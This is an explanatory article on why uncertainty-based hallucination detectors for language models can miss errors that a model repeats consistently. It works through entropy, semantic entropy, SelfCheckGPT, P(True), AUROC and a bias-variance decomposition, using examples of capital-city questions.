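# Why uncertainty-based hallucination detectors can reflect a model's bias rather than its error rate

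## What a hallucination detector is meant to measure

A hallucination detector is a program that takes a language model's answer, or sometimes only the question, and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be false. Developers can't check every answer by hand, so they use these scores to decide which answers to show, withhold or pass to a person. Many of the best-known detectors are uncertainty-based, meaning that they measure the model's own uncertainty. They use the probabilities the model gave to its words, ask the question several times and measure how far the answers agree, or ask the model how likely it is to be right. They never compare an answer with the truth. An outcome-based detector starts from answers that someone has graded right or wrong against a key.

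Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) introduced HalluciBot, an outcome-based detector that predicts from the question alone whether a model will get it wrong, in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* They contrasted it with techniques based on entropy, log-probability or a model, writing that "these methods focus on the model's bias while we focus on empirical estimates". They took the list of techniques from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which describes the premise behind uncertainty-based detection as the idea that hallucinations originate in the model's uncertainty, so estimating the uncertainty should find them.

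Watson and colleagues use "bias" loosely and do not define it, but they do not mean prejudice. In statistics, bias is the part of an error that remains however often the measurement is repeated. If a scale reads 200 grams heavy, ten weighings of the same parcel will agree closely and give no hint of the extra 200 grams. A language model is biased in this sense on a question when its answers centre on something false. An uncertainty score measures how much the answers vary and misses this bias altogether, so the claim that the score reflects a model's bias is close to backwards if taken strictly. The sensible reading is that the bias carries over into the score, because a detector built on the model's confidence gives a low risk score where the model is systematically and confidently wrong. Watson and colleagues come close to this reading when they call high agreement on an incorrect answer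 a "misconception".

The term "empirical estimates" is also loose, because counting how many of ten answers agree is just as empirical as counting how many are correct. Only the second count requires an answer key.

### Why one question can get several answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities, and picks the next token at random according to them. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature that controls how random the choice is. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called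 greedy decoding. Developers accept the randomness because, according to the 2023 survey, the most likely text is often surprisingly poor. However, a higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, and some of them begin a false statement.

A model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. In other cases, some of the attempts are correct. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which sometimes gives the correct answer (KRAS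 G12C) and sometimes the wrong variant (KRAS G12D).

How consistent a model looks depends partly on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 90% and a single rival 10%. The chance that fifteen samples all give the favoured answer is then about 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, it is about 83% for the same model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question at 0.5, while Watson and colleagues sampled at 1.0, so counts of "consistent" errors from the two papers are not directly comparable.

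### What counts as a hallucination

For the purpose of detection, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a similar phrase, "confident, plausible falsehoods", in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A wrong guess that begins with "I'm not sure, but" does not count, because the reader has been warned.

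In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. In detection experiments, "hallucination" therefore often means any answer that the grader marked wrong.

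An older use of the word covers text that a supplied document does not support, such as a summary containing a figure that is nowhere in the article. This is a separate problem. The figure may even be true, and the way to check it is to read the article. (The list that Watson and colleagues borrowed comes from the survey's discussion of this problem, though the survey describes uncertainty methods for factual errors as well.)

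"Confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings in this research. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings. It is safer to use "scattered error" for one that changes from sample to sample and "repeated error" for one that appears in all or nearly all samples.

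### Spread, error rate and overall error rate

When a model answers the same question ten times, the spread is how much the answers differ from one another, and the error rate on that question is the share of answers that are wrong. We need to know the right answer to measure the error rate, but not the spread.

The spread of a model's answers can be unrelated to its error rate. Besides the birthday question, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The error rate was 100% on both questions, but the birthday question drew three different answers in three attempts, while the letter question drew only two in ten. A detector that measures spread would therefore rate the letter count as more reliable.

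HalluciBot's training data show how error rates vary from question to question. Watson and colleagues collected six answers to each of 302,492 questions, five of them to reworded versions of the question. All six answers were right for 46% of the questions and wrong for 20%, while the remaining third had a mix of right and wrong answers. When all six answers are wrong, the error rate is the same whether they repeat one mistake or make six different ones.

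Averaging over many questions gives the model's overall error rate, which is the kind of figure benchmarks report. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate above 75% on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. An overall error rate is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't help someone decide which answers to check, because it assigns the same risk to all of them.

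Uncertainty-based detectors that rely on sampling measure the spread of a model's answers to a question, which people use as a stand-in for its error rate on that question. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is correct. How well the spread stands in for the error rate depends on how the answers divide among four cases.

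| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | Low risk score, deservedly | Repeated error: low risk score, and the detector misses it |
| **Samples differ** | High risk score, a false alarm | Scattered error: high risk score, and the detector catches it |

A false alarm leads to a needless check. Farquhar and colleagues report one in which a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Their method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. A repeated error does more harm, because the detector rates it as reliable. Drawing more samples does not help, because a hundred identical wrong answers vary no more than ten do.

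Farquhar and colleagues built their method for scattered errors. They set aside the case of a model that is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data, and warned that the method does not help when outputs are "systematically bad". Tan and colleagues later formally defined this kind of error. They call an error self-consistent when the model's greedy answer is wrong and all the random samples mean the same thing as that answer.

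*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) divides the errors a model repeats across samples into two kinds, according to the probability the model assigns to its words. "Knotted" errors have low probability, which could happen, for instance, when there are many ways to phrase one idea and each takes a small share. A token-probability score can still catch these errors, but agreement among samples cannot. "Entrenched" errors have high probability, so both kinds of score miss them. "The model's bias" most usefully refers to these Entrenched errors.

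### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers judge confidence scores by two standards, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the first batch and 30 of the second are right, calibration is perfect. If only 35 of the first batch are right, its accuracy is 70%, which is 20 points below its confidence. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In the second case it is half of 0.20 plus half of 0, or 0.10. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

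AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

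As Yona and colleagues point out, a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The opposite failure occurs when a model is right half the time and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but the calibration error is about 0.48 because the wrong answers all get 95% confidence.

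The first of these failures occurs in real training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated stated confidence. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not rise. Training had shifted the model's stated confidence among a few frequently used values until the average matched its accuracy, without making the model better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its correct ones.

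For detection, ranking matters more than calibration. A developer can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't change their order, so it can't fix poor ranking or improve the AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because agreement among samples is not really a probability. Yona and colleagues measured the effect of weak ranking using a simulated model that was well calibrated, wrong 25% of the time, and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

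AUROC can also hide a detector's failure on one kind of error, because it pools all errors together. An agreement score rates an error that the model repeats across samples the same as a right answer it repeats, and as more reliable than a right answer it gives less consistently, so the AUROC on repeated errors alone is at most 0.5. Suppose the same detector reaches 0.9 on scattered errors, and 30% of all errors are repeated. The pooled AUROC is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, which looks respectable even though the detector does no better than chance on the repeated errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) comes close to isolating repeated errors by keeping only answers in which the model's confidence was 0.95 or more. Among those, the AUROC of self-consistency (agreement among the model's own samples) was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

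## How the two kinds of detector compute their scores

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align With Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores, none of which needs an answer key, and sorts them by how much access to the model they need. White-box scores need the model's probabilities or internal states, which usually means running an open-weight model. Black-box scores need only text, so they also work on a commercial model that returns nothing else.

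### Scores from token probabilities

A model gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers. Long products become tiny, so software adds logarithms instead. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the sequence score is

U = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

The score is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the model becomes less sure. For a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, the product is 0.342 and the score, using natural logarithms, is 1.07 nats. The calculation needs no further samples and works on existing text. Agnimo and colleagues took answers that other researchers had collected and annotated, ran each one through the model that had written it, and read off the probabilities.

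Length raises the score even when the model is equally sure of every token. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a score of 1.05, while forty give 4.21. The usual remedy is to divide by L, which brings both scores to 0.105. Malinin and Gales (2020) did this in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* to compare long sequences with short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length has little theoretical basis and assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages with answers of varying length, but none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases.

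The assumption that length is unrelated to error can be badly wrong. When Llama-2-13B answered from supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues found that 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Dividing a detector's score by length discards that signal, but without the division, part of the detector's measured accuracy comes from length, which a word count would also capture.

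Averaging can also hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones. Suppose a sentence has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one token, a date, at 0.2. Its average −log p is 0.09, compared with 0.105 for a sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9, so the sentence with the doubtful date looks slightly more reliable. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore also tested the maximum of −log p, which is 1.61 for the sentence with the doubtful date and 0.105 for the other. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists the way token probabilities are combined among the things that change a model's measured confidence.

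Token entropy uses the whole probability distribution at each position, including the tokens the model did not pick:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

A detector then takes the average or the maximum over the answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, in which "raise" has a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy is about 0.90. If the software computes entropy after applying the temperature, the same three words give 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.04 at 2, even though what the model has learned hasn't changed.

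Entropy can vary even when the log-probability of the chosen token stays the same. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65.

Computing entropy also requires more access, because the developer needs the full distribution and many commercial services return at most a few top tokens. Manakul and colleagues had to compute it from the top five for GPT-3. A developer can instead run the text through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities, but Pesaranghader and Li warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty about text it didn't generate. When Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA, its probabilities performed noticeably worse than GPT-3's own.

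All of these scores combine uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model is equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", it is uncertain only about the wording, but each phrasing gets just part of the probability.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove the effect of phrasing. It has three steps.

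1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. A second model judges this. It sees the question along with each answer, since "Paris" on its own states nothing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy: SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of probability on meaning c.

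Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Published values are not always comparable, because the formula has changed. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages −log P(c) over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.20 for two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires, which gives 0.33. They also offer a discrete version that needs only text, because it replaces P(c) with the fraction of samples in the group. It performed about as well in their tests.

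A long passage needs extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues use a model to split the passage into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times. For each question, they compute the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the claim itself, and they average these values to get the claim's score.

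The score depends on several things besides whether an answer is true. One is mistakes in grouping answers by meaning. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, they found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Splitting one meaning into two groups raises the entropy, and merging two meanings into one group lowers it. Pesaranghader and Li describe a variant that groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. This variant could group "rates rose" with "rates fell" because the sentences are so similar.

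Entropy can also be high when a question has many right answers. If someone asks a model ten times to name a river in France and it names a different real one each time, the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, even though every answer is correct.

The evidence on sampling temperature is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to how they sampled. The difference may be because Kuhn and colleagues tested base models, while Farquhar and colleagues tested instruction-tuned ones.

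Kuhn and colleagues presented semantic entropy as a predictor of accuracy and ruled out only deception, which they contrasted with "merely being uncertain between many possible meaningful options". This makes it easier to read the method as a test for false answers in general. Farquhar and colleagues aimed it only at scattered errors, but their experiments counted every wrong answer, including repeated errors. They therefore reasonably describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds the errors it is meant for. For someone who wants to catch false answers of any kind, the result over all errors is the relevant measure, and it is not a lower bound.

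### Agreement among samples

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, while SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a particular answer by checking whether other samples support it. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a main answer at a temperature of 0, then drew 20 more samples at a temperature of 1. In the prompt-based version, a language model reads each sample and outputs whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. If 14 samples support a sentence, 5 do not, and 1 gets an unclear output, the score is 5.5/20, or 0.275.

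Another version uses an entailment model, which produces one number for "the sample entails the sentence" (z_e) and another for "the sample contradicts it" (z_c). The score for one sample is

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

and the detector averages this over the samples. Both versions need only text, but they also need a competent judge. Smaller models, including LLaMA and a smaller GPT-3, could not do the prompt version.

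Omissions distort these scores. A sample that never mentions a detail does not support it, so the prompt version penalises true but minor details that most samples leave out. The entailment version drops the "neutral" label that would normally cover an omission, so the result depends on whether the entailment or contradiction score is larger, even if both are small.

A detector can also score agreement more simply, by counting the different meanings among the samples or by taking one minus the share of samples in the largest group. With ten samples per TriviaQA question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Wrong answers therefore tend to come with more disagreement, but the average for wrong answers can still include many on which all ten samples agreed.

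Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Watson and colleagues compared six answers to the same wording of a question with one answer to each of six wordings. With varied wordings, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from 81.5 to 69.0 out of 100, while the most common answer was right 67.4% of the time instead of 68.7%. A threshold set using one wording would therefore flag more questions if the developer switched to varied wordings, even though the accuracy of the most common answers had barely changed.

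Another SelfCheckGPT variant builds a simple word-frequency model (an n-gram model) from the samples and uses it to estimate the probability of each token in the main answer. Manakul and colleagues note that with enough samples, this model converges to the language model that wrote them. More samples therefore give a better estimate of the language model's probabilities, but they don't correct for any probability it has placed on a falsehood.

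### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced P(True). The model first answers a question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and an instruction to label that answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A, and a detector can use 1 − P(True) or −log P(True) as its risk score.

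This requires the probability of a single token. If a service doesn't return that probability, the developer can ask several times and count the replies. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model reviews its forecast of interest rates three times and replies "yes" twice and "unsure" once, which gives a confidence of about 66%.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it reads back its own answer, not a measure of how much its answers vary. A model might give the same wrong answer ten times and still give it a low P(True), so the score could in principle catch a repeated error that agreement misses. But the same network produces both the answer and the score, so a falsehood learned in training can affect both. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which made those samples harder for the models to judge than answers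 written by people.

How well P(True) works depends a good deal on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding them mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped more on tasks with short answers than on tasks with long ones.

Worked examples also make the two kinds of detector harder to tell apart. Plain P(True) uses no graded answers, but in the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt contained up to 20 other questions, each with a proposed answer and its correct grade. They describe the method as supervised for that reason. This version is best thought of as an uncertainty score that also uses a small amount of grading.

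Stated confidence is even simpler and needs only text. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers waited until the model had answered, then asked it in a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100. They explained what 0, 70 and 100 should mean, told the model to output only the number, and divided it by 100 to get the score.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models rating their confidence from 0 to 100 pick from a small set of round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave a more useful signal. The round numbers also create ties, and the detector cannot rank tied answers.

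Rewording the request has a smaller effect, at least for strong models. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two phrasings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. These correlations are high, but even at 0.84 many answers can change places in a ranking. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more question sets and separates two kinds of rewording. Its robustness measure averaged 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence level. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable.

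A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which a chat model reported higher confidence when an answer was presented as its own than when the same answer seemed to come from the user. Because the answer is the same in both cases, at least part of the stated confidence doesn't depend on whether it is true.

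Because so many things influence the scores, different scores can flag quite different questions. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions and took the 10% that each score rated most uncertain. Of the questions flagged by either semantic entropy or P(True), only 8% were flagged by both. If each score flags 100 questions out of 1,000, that is an overlap of about 15 questions, compared with 10 expected by chance. This result comes from one model and one set of questions, so it may not generalise, but it is a reason to be wary of speaking of "the model's uncertainty" as if it were one quantity.

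Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all of these scores are a form of clustering, because they measure how tightly a model's answers group together but not whether those answers are correct. This describes semantic entropy and the agreement scores well. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True) by showing that answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters in the model's internal states. That is weaker evidence, because the model computes P(True) from those states, so some separation is to be expected. Their simpler point, that no step in the calculation uses information from outside the model, does apply to P(True).

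### Counting wrong answers

The outcome-based estimate takes one line. If a model gives n answers a₁ to a_n to a question whose correct answer is y, then

error rate ≈ (number of answers that differ from y) / n

Watson and colleagues used six answers per question. Kadavath and colleagues used 30 and computed the share of answers that are right rather than the error rate. They call this share the ground-truth P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". If 20 of the 30 answers are right, P(IK) is 0.67 and the error rate is 0.33.

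The formula hides two requirements. One is an answer key, which supplies y. The other is a grader that decides whether an answer differs from y, and graders make mistakes. Watson and colleagues used software that looks for a partial match between the answer and the key, ignoring capital letters. Kuhn and colleagues, who needed grades to test semantic entropy, accepted an answer if its Rouge-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", so this rule would reject a correct answer. (They report similar results with other rules, and short answers avoid this particular problem.)

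The accuracy of an outcome-based estimate depends on its answer key and its grader. If the key is outdated, the grader will mark up-to-date answers wrong every time. More samples won't correct this, for the same reason that they don't help an agreement score detect an error the model repeats.

Small samples make the estimated error rate noisy. If the true error rate is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.20 with six answers, 0.16 with ten and 0.09 with thirty. The estimate also depends on the temperature and wording used for sampling. A model can also have a low error rate without knowing anything. If asked for a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

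The greater limitation is that a new question has no answer key, and anyone who had one would not need a detector. Developers can therefore measure the error rate only on questions that someone has already answered. To assess a new question, they must train a predictor on the graded ones, as Watson and colleagues did with HalluciBot and Kadavath and colleagues did with a model that predicts P(IK). The predictor's score for a new question is an estimate based on that question's resemblance to old ones, not a count of errors.

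In an outcome-based method, someone grades the model's answers and the grades go into the score. Sampling doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and HalluciBot's training procedure all start by drawing several answers, and the same ten answers can be used to compute either kind of score. Ungraded samples can give a very precise estimate of how the model answers, but even a hundred thousand of them can't establish whether those answers are right.

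Both kinds of detector can involve training. Some of the scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested are computed by fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal states on training examples, then measuring how far a new response lies from it. This distance shows how unusual the response is, but it has no direct connection to correctness because the fitting uses no grades.

Some detectors are tested against grades but don't use them to compute their scores. To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had people grade 1,908 sentences by GPT-3 as accurate or inaccurate, and 73% contained at least some false information. They used these grades only to measure how well the detector worked.

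Graded answers can also be used afterwards, to measure calibration. Pesaranghader and Li recommend expected calibration error to address confident errors, which they say entropy misses completely. This measure averages over many graded answers, so it can show that a model is overconfident in general but not which answers are wrong.

### Three questions, ten answers each

Suppose a model answers three questions about capital cities ten times each. For Canada, it says Ottawa (correct) nine times and Toronto once. For Australia, it says Sydney nine times and Canberra (correct) once. For Tanzania, it says Dodoma (correct) five times, Dar es Salaam three times and Arusha twice. Assume the model's probabilities match these proportions.

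The entropy for Canada is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. The calculation for Australia is the same. For Tanzania, the entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.030 nats.

| Question | Ten answers (correct one in bold) | −log p of the most common answer | Entropy (nats) | Share of samples that disagree with the most common answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
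| 1. Capital of Canada | **Ottawa** 9, Toronto 1 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2. Capital of Australia | Sydney 9, **Canberra** 1 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3. Capital of Tanzania | **Dodoma** 5, Dar es Salaam 3, Arusha 2 | 0.693 | 1.030 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three uncertainty scores are highest for Tanzania and identical for Canada and Australia, although Australia has by far the highest error rate of the three. If a developer shows users the most common answer to each question but withholds the one with the highest entropy, users won't see Dodoma, which is correct, but will see Sydney, which is wrong. The AUROC of entropy on these three answers is 0.25, because the wrong answer ties with one correct answer and ranks as safer than the other.

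An agreement score for individual answers can warn a user about a correct answer and approve a wrong one. Suppose the model shows a user its rare correct answer, Canberra. Nine of the ten samples disagree with it, so its risk score is 0.9, while Sydney would have received 0.1.

Scores calculated from the model's answers and probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the model's error rate on the question would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but its answers, probabilities and scores would stay the same.

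How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model strongly favours a wrong answer, as this one does on Australia. If 95 of every 100 lopsided splits favour the right answer, low entropy is good evidence that an answer is correct, and a detector based on it will be useful despite the five it gets wrong. Calculating that rate requires grading the answers as well as measuring their entropy.

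The scores compare as follows.

| Score | What it needs | What it measures | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The probability of each token in the answer | How likely the model was to write exactly this text | Length, phrasing |
| Length-normalised log-probability | The same | The model's average confidence per token | Phrasing, safe words that hide a doubtful one |
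| Token entropy | The full probability distribution at each position | How widely the model spreads its choice of next token | Temperature, synonyms |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples, a judge of entailment and, except in the discrete version, token probabilities | How widely the model's answers spread over different meanings | Temperature, strictness of grouping, questions with many right answers |
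| SelfCheckGPT agreement | Several samples as text and a judge model | How far other samples fail to support a sentence | Details that samples leave out, temperature |
| P(True) | The probability of one token in a follow-up reply | The model's assessment of its own answer | Prompt format, examples, whether the model sees other samples |
| Stated confidence | A follow-up reply as text | The confidence level the model writes out | The scale, the wording, whose answer it seems to be |
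| Error rate on the question | Several samples, an answer key and a grader | The share of the model's answers that are wrong | Mistakes in the key or grader, temperature, too few samples |
| Predictor trained on graded questions | The new question, plus many old ones with graded answers | An estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong | How far the new question differs from the old ones |

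## Theory: what a model's output distribution can reveal about error

As the example of Australia's capital showed, the error rate on a question with one correct answer depends on which answer is correct, but measures of spread such as entropy do not. The ten answers about Tanzania's capital would have an error rate of 0.5 with Dodoma as the correct answer, 0.7 with Dar es Salaam and 0.8 with Arusha.

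This relabelling argument doesn't rule out a statistical link between spread and error. Models learn from text about the world, and people mostly write true things about capital cities, so the model's favoured answer is usually right. But this link comes from the training text, so no formula applied to the same probabilities can guarantee it.

Let m be the probability a model gives its most likely answer to a question. If that answer is correct, the error rate on the question is 1 − m. If it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 1 − m, so the error rate is at least m. When m is 0.9, for example, the error rate is either 0.1 or at least 0.9. High agreement therefore rules out intermediate error rates, but telling whether the rate is low or high requires an assumption about whether the most likely answer is correct.

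Now let q be the fraction of questions on which the favourite is correct, and suppose for simplicity that each question draws only two answers. The average error rate at a given m is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its more likely answer with probability m. If that answer is true with probability q, the expected error rate of a sampled answer is q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m. When q is 0.8, the error rate falls from 0.44 at m = 0.6 to 0.26 at m = 0.9, so more agreement among samples means fewer errors. When q is 0.5, the error rate is 0.5 at any level of agreement. When q is 0.3, it rises from 0.54 to 0.66 over the same range of m, so more agreement means more errors. A wider spread of answers therefore indicates a higher error rate only if the model's most likely answers are true more often than not.

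If a developer shows users the favourite answer, the agreement score is useful only under a stronger assumption, that the favourite is right more often when agreement is higher. If the favourite's probability of being right, q, is 0.8 at every level of agreement, one shown answer in five is wrong whether or not the samples agreed, and the agreement score has an AUROC of 0.5 on the shown answers.

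### Splitting the error into bias and variance

The part of the error that spread misses has an exact size. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 (a "one-hot" vector). With Sydney first and Canberra second, a sample of "Sydney" is (1, 0), the truth y is (0, 1), and the average of the model's samples is p = (0.9, 0.1). The squared distance between the average and the truth is

|p − y|² = |p|² − 2p_y + 1

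where |p|² is the sum of the squared probabilities and p_y is the probability of the correct answer. Adding 1 − |p|² to both sides gives

|p − y|² + (1 − |p|²) = 2(1 − p_y) = 2 × error rate

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and estimating it requires an answer key. The second is the variance, which equals the chance that two independent samples give different answers, so it can be estimated just by sampling the model.

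| Question | Variance | Squared bias | Sum | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Capital of Australia | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 0.9 |
| Capital of Tanzania | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Canada and Australia have the same variance, so the difference between their error rates comes entirely from bias. Across the three questions, variance makes up 0.98 of the 3.00 total, or about a third.

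Since squared bias can't be negative, the error rate is at least half the variance. A sharper minimum is 1 − m, where m is the most common answer's share of the samples. If ten samples split five, three and two, and only one answer can be right, at least half of them are wrong, and we can know this without an answer key. Spread therefore sets a minimum for the error rate but doesn't limit how high it can be. Ten identical samples could all be right or all be wrong.

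Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, split the misclassification rate in this way. They also warned that using observed frequencies to calculate the squared bias and variance gives skewed estimates. With ten samples from a model whose true variance is 0.18, the variance estimate averages 0.162, and the squared bias estimate is too high by the same 0.018 on average. Comparing every pair of samples corrects the error in the variance estimate. Ten samples that split nine to one contain 45 pairs, of which 9 differ, so the corrected estimate is 0.2.

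The squared bias of 0.02 for Canada may seem odd, since the model favours the right answer. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* notes a related oddity in Kohavi and Wolpert's decomposition, which can assign bias even to the best possible classifier. Other decompositions compare the truth with the most common answer instead of the average one. Under these, Canada and Tanzania have no bias and Australia does, which is closer to the idea of bias as answers that centre on something false.

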